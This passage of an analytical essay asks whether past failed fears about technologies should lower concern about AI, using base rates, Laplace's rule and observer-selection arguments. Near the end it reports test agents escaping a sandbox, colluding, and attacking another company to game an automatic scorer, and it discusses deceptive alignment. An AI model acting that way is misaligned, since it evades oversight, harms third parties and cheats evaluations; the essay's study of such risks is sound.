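That leaves Baldwin's bombers and Ehrlich's famine as the clearest cases in which the predicted ruin did not happen by the time it was due. If someone had given each a 90% chance, independently of the other, then by her estimates the chance that neither would happen was 1%, so she was almost certainly overconfident. If she had given each a 10% chance, the chance that neither would happen was 81%, and she would have no particular reason to think she had been wrong. The record is therefore strong evidence against people who were sure of ruin, but hardly counts against those who thought it a small but serious possibility. Landau-Taylor himself concludes only that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he accepts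 that technology's power to destroy keeps growing.

### A dataset nobody has built

None of this evidence shows whether people overestimate technological danger on average. Of Mazur's 31 warnings, 58% proved true, but nobody recorded how sure the people behind them were. If they had been 90% sure, they were overconfident, whereas if they had been 30% sure, they had not worried enough.

Sceptics of current fears often treat the question as settled. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), for example, describes concern about generative AI as a familiar kind of "tech panic". Partly in response, someone worried about AI publicly called for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe, and suggested a budget of up to $20,000. The dataset would record, among other things, whether the people giving the warning had worked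 on the technology and whether their reasons could have withstood scrutiny at the time. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a dataset. Existing collections of dated technology forecasts usually cover when an invention would arrive rather than what harm it would do.

To measure how much warnings overestimated harm, researchers would need a probability and a severity for each warning, the outcome, and any precautions people took. Raters would usually have to infer the probability from the wording, and hindsight bias could lead them to read the outcome into the text. It would be safer to use raters who do not recognise the technology, which is possible for an obscure food dye but not for the atomic bomb. The researchers would also need a list of harms that nobody predicted, because warnings alone can reveal false alarms but not missed dangers.

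Researchers would also need many more cases. Suppose people typically give a technological danger a 20% chance when the true figure is 10%. Using a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 80 independent warnings to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error. Mazur's 31 warnings would have been too few even if each had included a probability.

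## Whether the failed fears of the past count against fears of AI

Nobody has measured how far people overestimate technological danger, but many people who are calm about AI argue as though the result were in. Their argument runs:

1. People have feared most new technologies.
2. Nearly all of those fears proved wrong or exaggerated.
3. AI is a new technology.
4. Fears of AI are therefore probably wrong or exaggerated.

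The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, but he conceded that a panic can begin with "what may be a legitimate concern" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Fortune (2023) noted that AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in.

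Yann LeCun argued along the same lines later that month at a debate in Toronto, where he opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). He reminded the audience that Socrates was against writing, that the Catholic Church was against the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the other side, said AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

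The shortest version of the argument is that people once thought coffee was dangerous, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who discusses an online thread making this argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He admits that his own side, which worries about AI, argues in much the same way. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one. Rutherford's mistake is no better as evidence that superintelligence is possible than the coffee scare is as evidence that AI is safe.

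How much a single example should count depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose we don't know whether 90% or 30% of past fears were false alarms. A fear picked at random is three times as likely to be a false alarm if the share is 90% as it is if the share is 30%, so a false alarm found this way is some evidence for the higher figure. But if the speaker went looking for a false alarm, they would have found one either way, so the coffee story is no evidence for either figure.

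A stronger version of the argument relies on a trend. Over two centuries people have adopted one alarming technology after another, and on the whole they have grown richer and lived longer. They found the faults and fixed them, or learned to live with them. If this has happened dozens of times in very different circumstances, it will probably happen again. This version is consistent with the terrible harm done by asbestos and leaded petrol, because people eventually noticed it and the damage stopped well short of ruin.

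But destructive power also grew over the same two centuries. In 1900 no government could destroy a city in a minute, and by 1960 several could. Extrapolating from this trend gives a different forecast for AI than extrapolating from living standards. To choose between the forecasts, we need some idea of why past technologies did no more harm than they did, and whether that reason still applies.

### Fears of very different things

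The premise that people have feared most new technologies is true only if "feared" is defined broadly. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes how Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe, asked the Doge in the 1470s to act against the printing press. As a monk he was outraged that young girls could now buy Ovid cheaply, and he was also losing his living as a scribe.

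Many of the fears in popular collections are like the monk's. In the 1930s, for instance, articles warned that radio would keep children indoors and leave them weak and mentally undeveloped. Such fears are relevant to the worry that chatbots will make students lazy.

The scribe's fear has been right more often than people usually think. The skilled workers who led the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the English midlands and north in the 1810s, were right about what the machines would do to them, though the movement's name now stands for foolish opposition to progress. For roughly three decades before the 1840s, profits and productivity rose in Britain while wages and living standards did not. Transformer's essay concludes that opposition to AI will probably fail as the Luddites' did. It may, but the failure of a protest doesn't show that the prediction behind it was wrong.

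Very few of the old fears were about mass death. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world", but there is little sign that anyone seriously thought so. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. New Yorkers sensibly wanted overhead electric wires buried after a lineman died on them in public in 1889. Alexander points out that kings and queens feared coffee houses as places where people would plot revolution, and people did plot there, so coffee is a poor example of a failed fear.

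In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, because he thought it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. That would have been as bad as the extinction some people fear from AI, but physicists with the relevant expertise had examined the idea and rejected it. AI researchers have not similarly agreed to reject the fear of extinction from AI, and Bengio, one of the most cited of them, argued in a Toronto debate that AI poses an existential threat.

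Most of the failed fears of the past were about morals, minds and jobs. They give some reason to discount similar fears about AI, but hardly any reason to discount the fear of extinction.

### Whether nearly all the fears failed

The premise that nearly all past fears were wrong or exaggerated is false for the only fairly representative list anyone has studied, Mazur's list of health warnings, of which 58% proved true. The premise looks true in collections of old newspaper cuttings because the collectors chose technologies that turned out well. Passenger airships, for example, never appear in them, because the people who thought airships dangerous were right. These collections support only a weaker premise, that people usually overestimate the danger of technologies that later prove safe. We could apply that premise to AI only if we already knew that AI will prove safe, which is the point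 in dispute.

Alexander adds that people worried too little about some dangers, including tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin. He argues that anyone who wants to use "people panic about new things" as a rule of thumb has to show that panic is more common than neglect, and he doubts that anybody has.

A fear can be exaggerated and still concern a serious danger. Before the Second World War, British planners overestimated deaths from bombing at least tenfold, but the bombing still killed tens of thousands of people. If a 30% estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is also too high by a factor of ten, the chance is 3%, and few people would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing.

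### Which past cases AI belongs with

People can all accept that AI is a new technology, but they disagree about which earlier things it most resembles, and so about which reference class to use.

The most developed case for classing AI with ordinary technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call a technology normal if people can keep it under control and it changes society over decades, so a normal technology can matter as much as electricity or the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from getting people and firms to adopt them. They argue that methods can improve suddenly, but that harm comes mainly from use, which spreads slowly. Electricity didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly forty years after Edison's first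 central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its makers' tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

Slow adoption would explain why the reassuring trend has held, because it lets people discover failures while they are small. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the owner would shut it down, and nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important. They think the right comparison for accidents is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe power stations, because a country that has a reactor accident suffers most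 of the damage itself.

The ordinary technologies with which Narayanan and Kapoor class AI have done serious harm. The steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries all neglected safety until regulation forced them to pay for it, and the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and exploitation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring inequality, surveillance and job losses, and they want people to worry about those more than about extinction. An optimist who cites them to show that fears of AI are overblown leaves out these concerns. Their analysis also excludes military AI, the part of the field that most resembles weapons.

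Others think AI differs in kind from anything in that class. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, he agreed that many people who warned about earlier general-purpose technologies were wrong. But he said the danger of nuclear weapons turned out to be real, and that governments treat them very differently from the internet. He added that a system doing the kind of thinking people do could automate the work of automation itself, and that he knew of no earlier technology like that. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, knows these systems well, but his metaphor is not evidence that they are hard to control.

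If AI is more like a creature than a tool, the closest precedent may be the arrival of a more capable species, which is alarming because our species spread from a small population in Africa and every other human species died out. Robin Hanson reads the history differently. He thinks that in each of the three great jumps in growth, which he identifies with the first humans, farming and industry, large parts of the existing world took off together, and no tiny part wiped out the rest. The extinction of the Neanderthals counts against his reading of the first jump. But nobody designed humans to be useful to Neanderthals or tested them beforehand, as people do with AI. Because there are so few such cases, and all of them differ from AI in this way, they show what could happen but can't be used to estimate a base rate.

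Every technology is different in some way, so calling AI "different in kind" isn't enough to set aside the record of past technologies. The difference matters if it stops people from discovering failures early. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the most serious candidate, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during testing and does harm once it has gained enough power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can handle, partly with AI's help. If they are right, developers will find dangerous faults early, as they did with past technologies. But there will be no early failures to learn from if a system can hide its faults until it is powerful enough to do serious harm. Past technologies offer little guidance on this risk, since even Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests only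 because engineers had programmed them to.

A person who cannot decide between classes can give each a weight. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% if AI is ordinary and 20% if it is not. (All these figures are for illustration.) Someone who is 80% sure that AI is ordinary should put the chance at

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%,

and someone who is 95% sure should put it at just under 2%. The break-even point of 4% in the earlier example lies between them. Most of the 4.8% comes from the class she thinks less likely, so a small change in her confidence about the class matters more than a long list of further ordinary technologies that did no great harm.

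### What a clean record is worth

Suppose people did agree on a class, and that nothing in it had ever caused a catastrophe. The chance for the next member would still not be zero. A simple way to estimate it comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened s times in n cases, his rule puts the probability that it will happen in the next case at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

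| Record | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe in 2 cases | 25% |
| No catastrophe in 10 cases | 8% |
| No catastrophe in 50 cases | 2% |
| One catastrophe in 50 cases | 4% |
| No catastrophe in 1,000 cases | 0.1% |

After ten failed warnings of catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/12 that the next one will come true, and after fifty it gives 1/52. A probability of one in a thousand would take about a thousand failed warnings, and nobody has a list of a thousand technologies that serious people expected to cause a catastrophe.

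The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. That makes the starting estimate 50%, which is far too gloomy for most technologies. Another common starting assumption, which favours rates near 0 and 100%, gives 4.5% after ten clean cases and 1% after fifty. The starting assumption affects the answer more when the list of past cases is short.

The estimate also depends on which fears are counted. In Rational Optimist Society's *The only AI fear to take seriously*, an interview with Pessimists Archive founder Louis Anslow, the host compares the panic over AI to those over the Walkman, coffee and chess. Adding those three to a list of ten would lower Laplace's estimate from 8.3% to 6.7%, although nobody thought a Walkman could kill millions of people. A strict list would contain only predictions of ruin whose dates have passed. The clearest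 examples are Baldwin's prediction about bombers and Ehrlich's prediction of famine. Using only those two gives 25%, a figure that comes almost entirely from the rule's starting point.

A prediction without a date cannot be listed among the failed ones. Pessimists Archive complains that Eliezer Yudkowsky will never name a date after which he would admit he was wrong about AI. The complaint is fair, but without a date his forecast cannot yet count as a failure.

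### Why nobody can look back on an extinction

A list of past fears about technology could never include one that had killed everyone. People will always find that their species has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or they were very lucky. This is an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because only survivors can see the evidence.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect makes estimates based on past frequencies systematically too low for disasters that would leave no observers, such as the very worst asteroid impacts. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised the same problem in *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, which discusses fears that a particle collider might destroy the planet. They warned against inferring that such catastrophes are rare just because the Earth has lasted more than four billion years. *Don't Be Comforted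 by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post by Cold Button Issues, applies the idea to failed prophecies, suggesting that doomsday preachers may, for all we know, be very good at predicting doom, since nobody would be left to see the predictions that came true.

Smaller disasters don't have this problem, because a technology that killed a tenth of humanity would still leave billions of people to record it. The absence of such disasters is therefore ordinary evidence that they are rare.

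The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the effect makes no difference even for extinction. In Thomas (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, he imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. Suppose ten technologies have each carried the same risk of extinction, and that this risk was either 1% or 10%, with even odds. Humanity would survive all ten with a probability of 90% if the risk was 1%, and 35% if it was 10%. When the Martian sees us survive, she should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to

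0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90) = 28%.

Survival is more likely when the risk is low, so our survival is evidence of a low risk. Someone who thinks observer selection makes this evidence worthless would say that we, unlike the Martian, must stay at 50%. Thomas replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could not have had different evidence.

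Thomas explains the opposite intuition with an example. A man seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he picked them for being alive. He would have learned a lot if he had picked them at random when they were young and all ten had reached 100. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is like a run of coin tosses, where a thousand tails in a row are good evidence that heads is unlikely.

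Not everyone accepts this. When a commenter made a similar argument under the Cold Button Issues post, the blogger told them to imagine an assassin who kills everybody whose coin lands heads too often. The survivors, the blogger said, would know their results were biased. *Against Anthropic Shadow* supports Thomas's view but describes its own conclusion as extremely uncertain, while *A Pin and a Balloon* claims that the main objections to the anthropic shadow fail. Still, Thomas's Martian example is hard to answer. She knows the same facts about the Earth as we do, and it would be odd if our estimate had to differ from hers just because a catastrophe would have killed us.

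Whether survival counts as evidence matters less for technology than it seems to, because the record is so short. In the example, the risk from the next technology is 3.5% if survival counts and 5.5% if it doesn't. The gap would become large only with fifty such technologies, when the figures would be 1.1% and 5.5%. Humanity's much longer survival before modern technology can't supply the missing cases. *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that longer record to estimate the risk from natural causes, and deliberately leaves out nuclear weapons and climate change, which our ancestors did not face.

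People can partly avoid the problem by looking for near misses. If asteroids had often come close to wiping out life, they should have left signs, and a commenter on the blog post notes that scientists have found few or none. This method works for dangers that vary in severity, but not for a collider that would either do nothing or destroy the planet. People who fear a deceptive AI system think its failures might be similarly all or nothing.

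### How far to lower an estimate

The argument from past fears is strongest against someone who worries about AI mainly because other people do. Many people also worried about the technologies on the list, so she should go back to the base rate for whichever class she thinks fits best, perhaps 2% or 8% by Laplace's rule.

Someone with reasons specific to AI can reach a higher estimate, but the record of past fears determines how strong those reasons have to be. Going from 1 in 52 to 20% means multiplying the odds of catastrophe by about 13, so the person would have to be about 13 times as likely to find such reasons if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. Starting from 1 in 12, a factor of just under 3 is enough. Eloquent warnings are weak evidence, because the failed predictions of famine and bombing were eloquent too. A test in which a system concealed what it was doing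 might be stronger evidence.

Even if a critic persuades a worried person to cut her estimate from 20% to 2%, the risk may still be high enough to justify a precaution. In the earlier example, a precaution that halved a loss of 1,000 was worth taking at any probability above 0.4%, which is a fifth of the lower estimate.

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They resolved the uncertainty by measuring its path more precisely. Counting the earlier asteroids that had missed would not have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does disastrous things its makers and users never intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is.

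## How warnings and reassurances about AI have fared

Some predictions about AI are now old enough to check. They are more direct evidence than the record of food dyes and bombers, as long as warnings and reassurances face the same questions. The table shows who made each claim and when, how probable they said it was, what happened, and which precautions could have changed the result. The last column gives the position in November 2026, because some claims have not yet reached their dates. (Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, and *AI 2027* is a detailed story about the near future.)

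| Claim | Stated probability | What happened | Precautions | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: people could misuse language models such as GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | None | No known misuse of GPT-2 by late 2019, but misuse of later models | OpenAI held back the full model for nine months | Overstated for GPT-2, right about its successors |
| Various experts, before the 2024 American election: AI fakes could flood voters | None | Some fakes in 2024, and many AI ads in 2026 | Official warnings, and chatbots that refused requests | Overstated for 2024 |
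| Forecasters, on a 2025 laboratory trial: AI would help many novices finish | 27% would finish with AI, 12% without | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | None, as the safety filters were off | Overstated for mid-2025 models |
| Amodei, 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years | "Could" | No widespread losses, but a gap for young workers | Few | Not due until 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: AI automates AI research in 2027 | None for the whole story | Progress in 2025 at about two thirds of the predicted pace | Few | Too fast for 2025, the rest not yet due |
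| OpenAI, 2026, by its actions: agents under test would stay off real networks | None | About 700 agents joined an attack on another company | An isolated test environment, without monitoring | Wrong |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it had trained a model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text, and that it would not release the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was milder than its reputation among critics of AI safety, who now often cite it as a false alarm. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam as possible misuses. It gave no probabilities and did not mention catastrophe. OpenAI said it was "not sure that it is the right decision" to withhold the full model.

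The company then released larger versions in stages. It reported in August that it had found no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review, although its partners had shown that GPT-2 could write text as credible as *New York Times* articles. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that other developers had already released larger models.

The delay probably does not explain why nobody found any misuse. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model by August, though some also released their versions in stages. Holding the model back could prevent only a little of the harm, because others could build it too. OpenAI had expected this and said the delay would mainly give researchers more time to discuss the problem.

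The verdict changes if the warning was about language models in general. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped in 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. The operation involved both impersonation and misleading news, which OpenAI had warned about seven years earlier. OpenAI had written about "large, general language models" as well as GPT-2, so both readings are fair. But it gave no date, so nobody can say whether the harm came sooner or later than it expected.

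### Fakes in the 2024 elections

The 2024 American presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that experts warned of a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and fabricated evidence of fraud.

Some people did try to deceive voters with AI. In January 2024, Democrats in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found that half involved no intent to deceive. They also thought that the deceptive material would have been cheap to produce without AI. Precautions may have helped a little. OpenAI said that in the month before the US presidential election, ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for images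 of the candidates, but people who wanted such images could use less strict tools.

Two years later, campaigns were using AI far more. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) cites figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the project had counted 220 ads that campaigns and other groups had made at least partly with AI. Sponsors had spent more than $137 million on these ads, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The project considers its count "almost certainly" low because AI is hard to detect, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026).

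*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) presents AI attack ads as the old fear realised. The spending shows how much campaigns use AI, but it doesn't measure how many voters are deceived. Jones Walker reports that some researchers think the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes has still not arrived, and that most of the 2026 material is closer to caricature.

Even a caricature can mislead people. One ad in North Carolina showed a state Senate candidate, who owns a yoga studio, in poses no human body could hold. The ad carried an AI disclaimer, and her opponent defended it as obvious parody, but her supporters still asked her how he had got into her studio.

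Voters can't rely on chatbots to detect the fakes either. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had generated.

The experts who warned about 2024 were wrong about the year. They were right about the harm if the 2026 ads changed what people believed or how they voted, but the election is too recent for researchers to know whether they did.

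### Novices in a laboratory

Many researchers fear that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this fear in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time.

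Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group (about 21 people) would complete the core tasks. In fact, 5 of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) did so. The preparedness paradox doesn't explain the forecasters' error, because the researchers used models without the usual safety filters.

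The fear had arisen partly because language models outperformed experts on written biology tests. Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The trial is still weaker reassurance than it sounds. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or made no difference. If all she hears is that the trial found no significant difference, her estimate that AI doubles the odds should fall only to

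(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.40.

(The 0.95 is roughly the chance of finding no significant difference if AI has no effect.)

The forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's margin of error for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so they could have been right about how much AI helps while badly overestimating how many novices would finish.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

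The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. But the novices worked on separate tasks with materials already in the laboratory, so in those respects their work was easier than a real attempt. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The trial therefore counts against claims that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into virologists, but it is poor evidence about what trained biologists could do with newer models.

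### Jobs

Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave no probability, and the five years do not end until 2030.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported an early result in August 2026, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

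The 19% figure measures the gap between the exposed group and their peers, so it does not mean that AI has destroyed 19% of the exposed group's jobs. If employment fell by 11% in the exposed group and grew by 10% among their peers, the gap would be about 19%. The gap could also have causes other than AI, such as a general slump in the industries that hire many young programmers.

Even if Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment proves wrong, a smaller group may still suffer badly, as the skilled workers who led the Luddites did. People who remember only the national figures may later decide there was nothing to worry about.

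At least one well-known warning about jobs has passed its deadline without coming true. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, software has become good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists, and a student who followed his advice would have given up a good career.

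### A scenario with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity around 2030. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that this much detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. But the detail also makes the story unusually easy to check, because many of its predictions have dates and numbers.

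Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in early 2026. They estimated that the progress they could measure had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, AI agents in the scenario scored 85% on a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, while the best published score that summer was about 75%. They judged most of the other predictions to be on track.

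If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, later events would slip further. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace this would take

23 / 0.65 = 35 months,

which puts it around March 2028. The authors had overestimated the speed of change, but a delay of one year would hardly matter to a government deciding whether to prepare.

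Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, so hindsight bias could have made them generous wherever a prediction had no number. The predictions for 2025 were also the least controversial part of the story, since they mostly concerned products and test scores. A forecaster could get all of them right by extending existing trends and still be wrong about whether AI would turn on people. The authors also didn't claim that the whole story was probable, and most of them expected systems as powerful as those in the story to arrive somewhat later than 2027.

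### Agents on real networks

Reassurances are harder to grade because people seldom say that something will not happen by a certain date. Sometimes an organisation's actions show what it expects. In 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. OpenAI did not run the monitoring software it used on much of its other work. In effect, it was relying on the models to stay inside, although it has not published any probability that they would.

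In July the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data. They obtained some private data and, separately, gained access to parts of OpenAI's own research network. No person had told them to attack either company.

OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

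The early accounts were milder. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had not acted with malicious intent and might not have considered their work cheating. METR's evidence supports the first point better than the second, because some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Others refused to take part. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) also reports that the attack was much larger than people had believed, since they had thought only one or two agents were involved.

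METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They admit the AI was often unreliable. Still, OpenAI also reported that the agents collaborated without permission and attacked a real company.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and in early July the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal system. OpenAI fixed some of the faults and restarted the tests. Hindsight probably makes these signs look clearer than they were, as it did with the signals before Pearl Harbor. But anyone could have seen before the attack that the tests had no monitoring.

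Better precautions might have prevented the harm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring methods with this incident in mind. In a later test, OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

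The product that most people use therefore seems much safer than the systems OpenAI was testing. A hundredfold reduction may still leave many incidents if enough agents are running. If one run in 1,000 went wrong without the protections, one in 100,000 would go wrong with them, and a company with a million runs a day would still have about ten incidents daily. (The starting rate is for illustration.)

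The incident also tests Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will discover AI's failures while they are small. OpenAI discovered this one before it caused a catastrophe, stopped the tests and later paused some of its training. But in their example, the owner of a misbehaving robot switches it off. OpenAI restarted its tests after the agents had caused an outage, so discovering a failure early helps only if people also understand what it means.

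Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions agents that accessed the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and altered another organisation's database. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* seems to describe the same Australian case, but calls it the hacking of a national healthcare database, which sounds considerably worse. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. That figure is second-hand, and readers can't tell how alarming it is without knowing what counts as a breach.

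These incidents show that AI agents can act outside their instructions on real networks, which makes one step in many catastrophe stories more credible. The five-step story in the earlier example had a 33% chance if each step was 80% likely. Someone who became certain that the system would gain access to important networks, but kept the other four estimates the same, should raise the total to 41% (0.8⁴). But OpenAI stopped these agents, so its experience does not support the final step, in which the system withstands every attempt to shut it down.

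### How the choice of cases tilts the table

Most of the five warnings in the table look overstated so far, and the one reassurance failed. But the entries were not chosen at random, so a reader could easily draw the wrong lesson from either group. GPT-2 is included because critics keep citing it, and the July attack because it was front-page news.

A different author could reverse the impression by choosing equally accurate entries. The researchers who thought in 2019 that holding back GPT-2 was pointless were offering a kind of reassurance, and it held up well for that model. The Australian case could have its own row as another failed reassurance. Each of the many old predictions that a particular job would disappear could also have a row, and most would count as failed warnings.

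Whether a warning or reassurance looks right also depends on when it is judged. In December 2024 the election warnings would have looked plainly wrong, with no sign yet of the AI ads that followed. In June 2026 most outsiders would have thought OpenAI's sandbox was working, although agents had already got around its restrictions. The warnings that remain unresolved could still prove right or wrong, and the largest of them, that AI will cause human extinction, is often made without a date.

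Forecasting panels reduce these problems by asking all their members the same dated questions about AI progress and risk before anybody knows the answers.

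## Methods for setting a level of concern about AI

Someone who worries about AI, or who thinks others worry too much, can use a forecasting panel's methods on her own by starting from a base rate, arguing against her own view, and putting dates on her predictions so that she can check them later. Researchers have tested some of these methods in experiments, but never on a danger as large or as distant as the worst that people fear from AI.

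### Starting from a base rate or a trend

Someone deciding how concerned to be about AI should start, before thinking about what is special about it, by writing down two or three reference classes it might belong to. They should then work out how often things in each class did serious harm and decide how much weight each class deserves. Writing the classes down first makes it harder to pick the one that gives the answer they wanted. They can then adjust for evidence about AI itself, such as the results of testing a chatbot.

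Davies and Roy-Stang report that people tend to give base rates too little weight but seldom ignore them completely, and that graphs of the probabilities can help.

The recent trend is the nearest thing to a base rate for something that changes from year to year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included specialists and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

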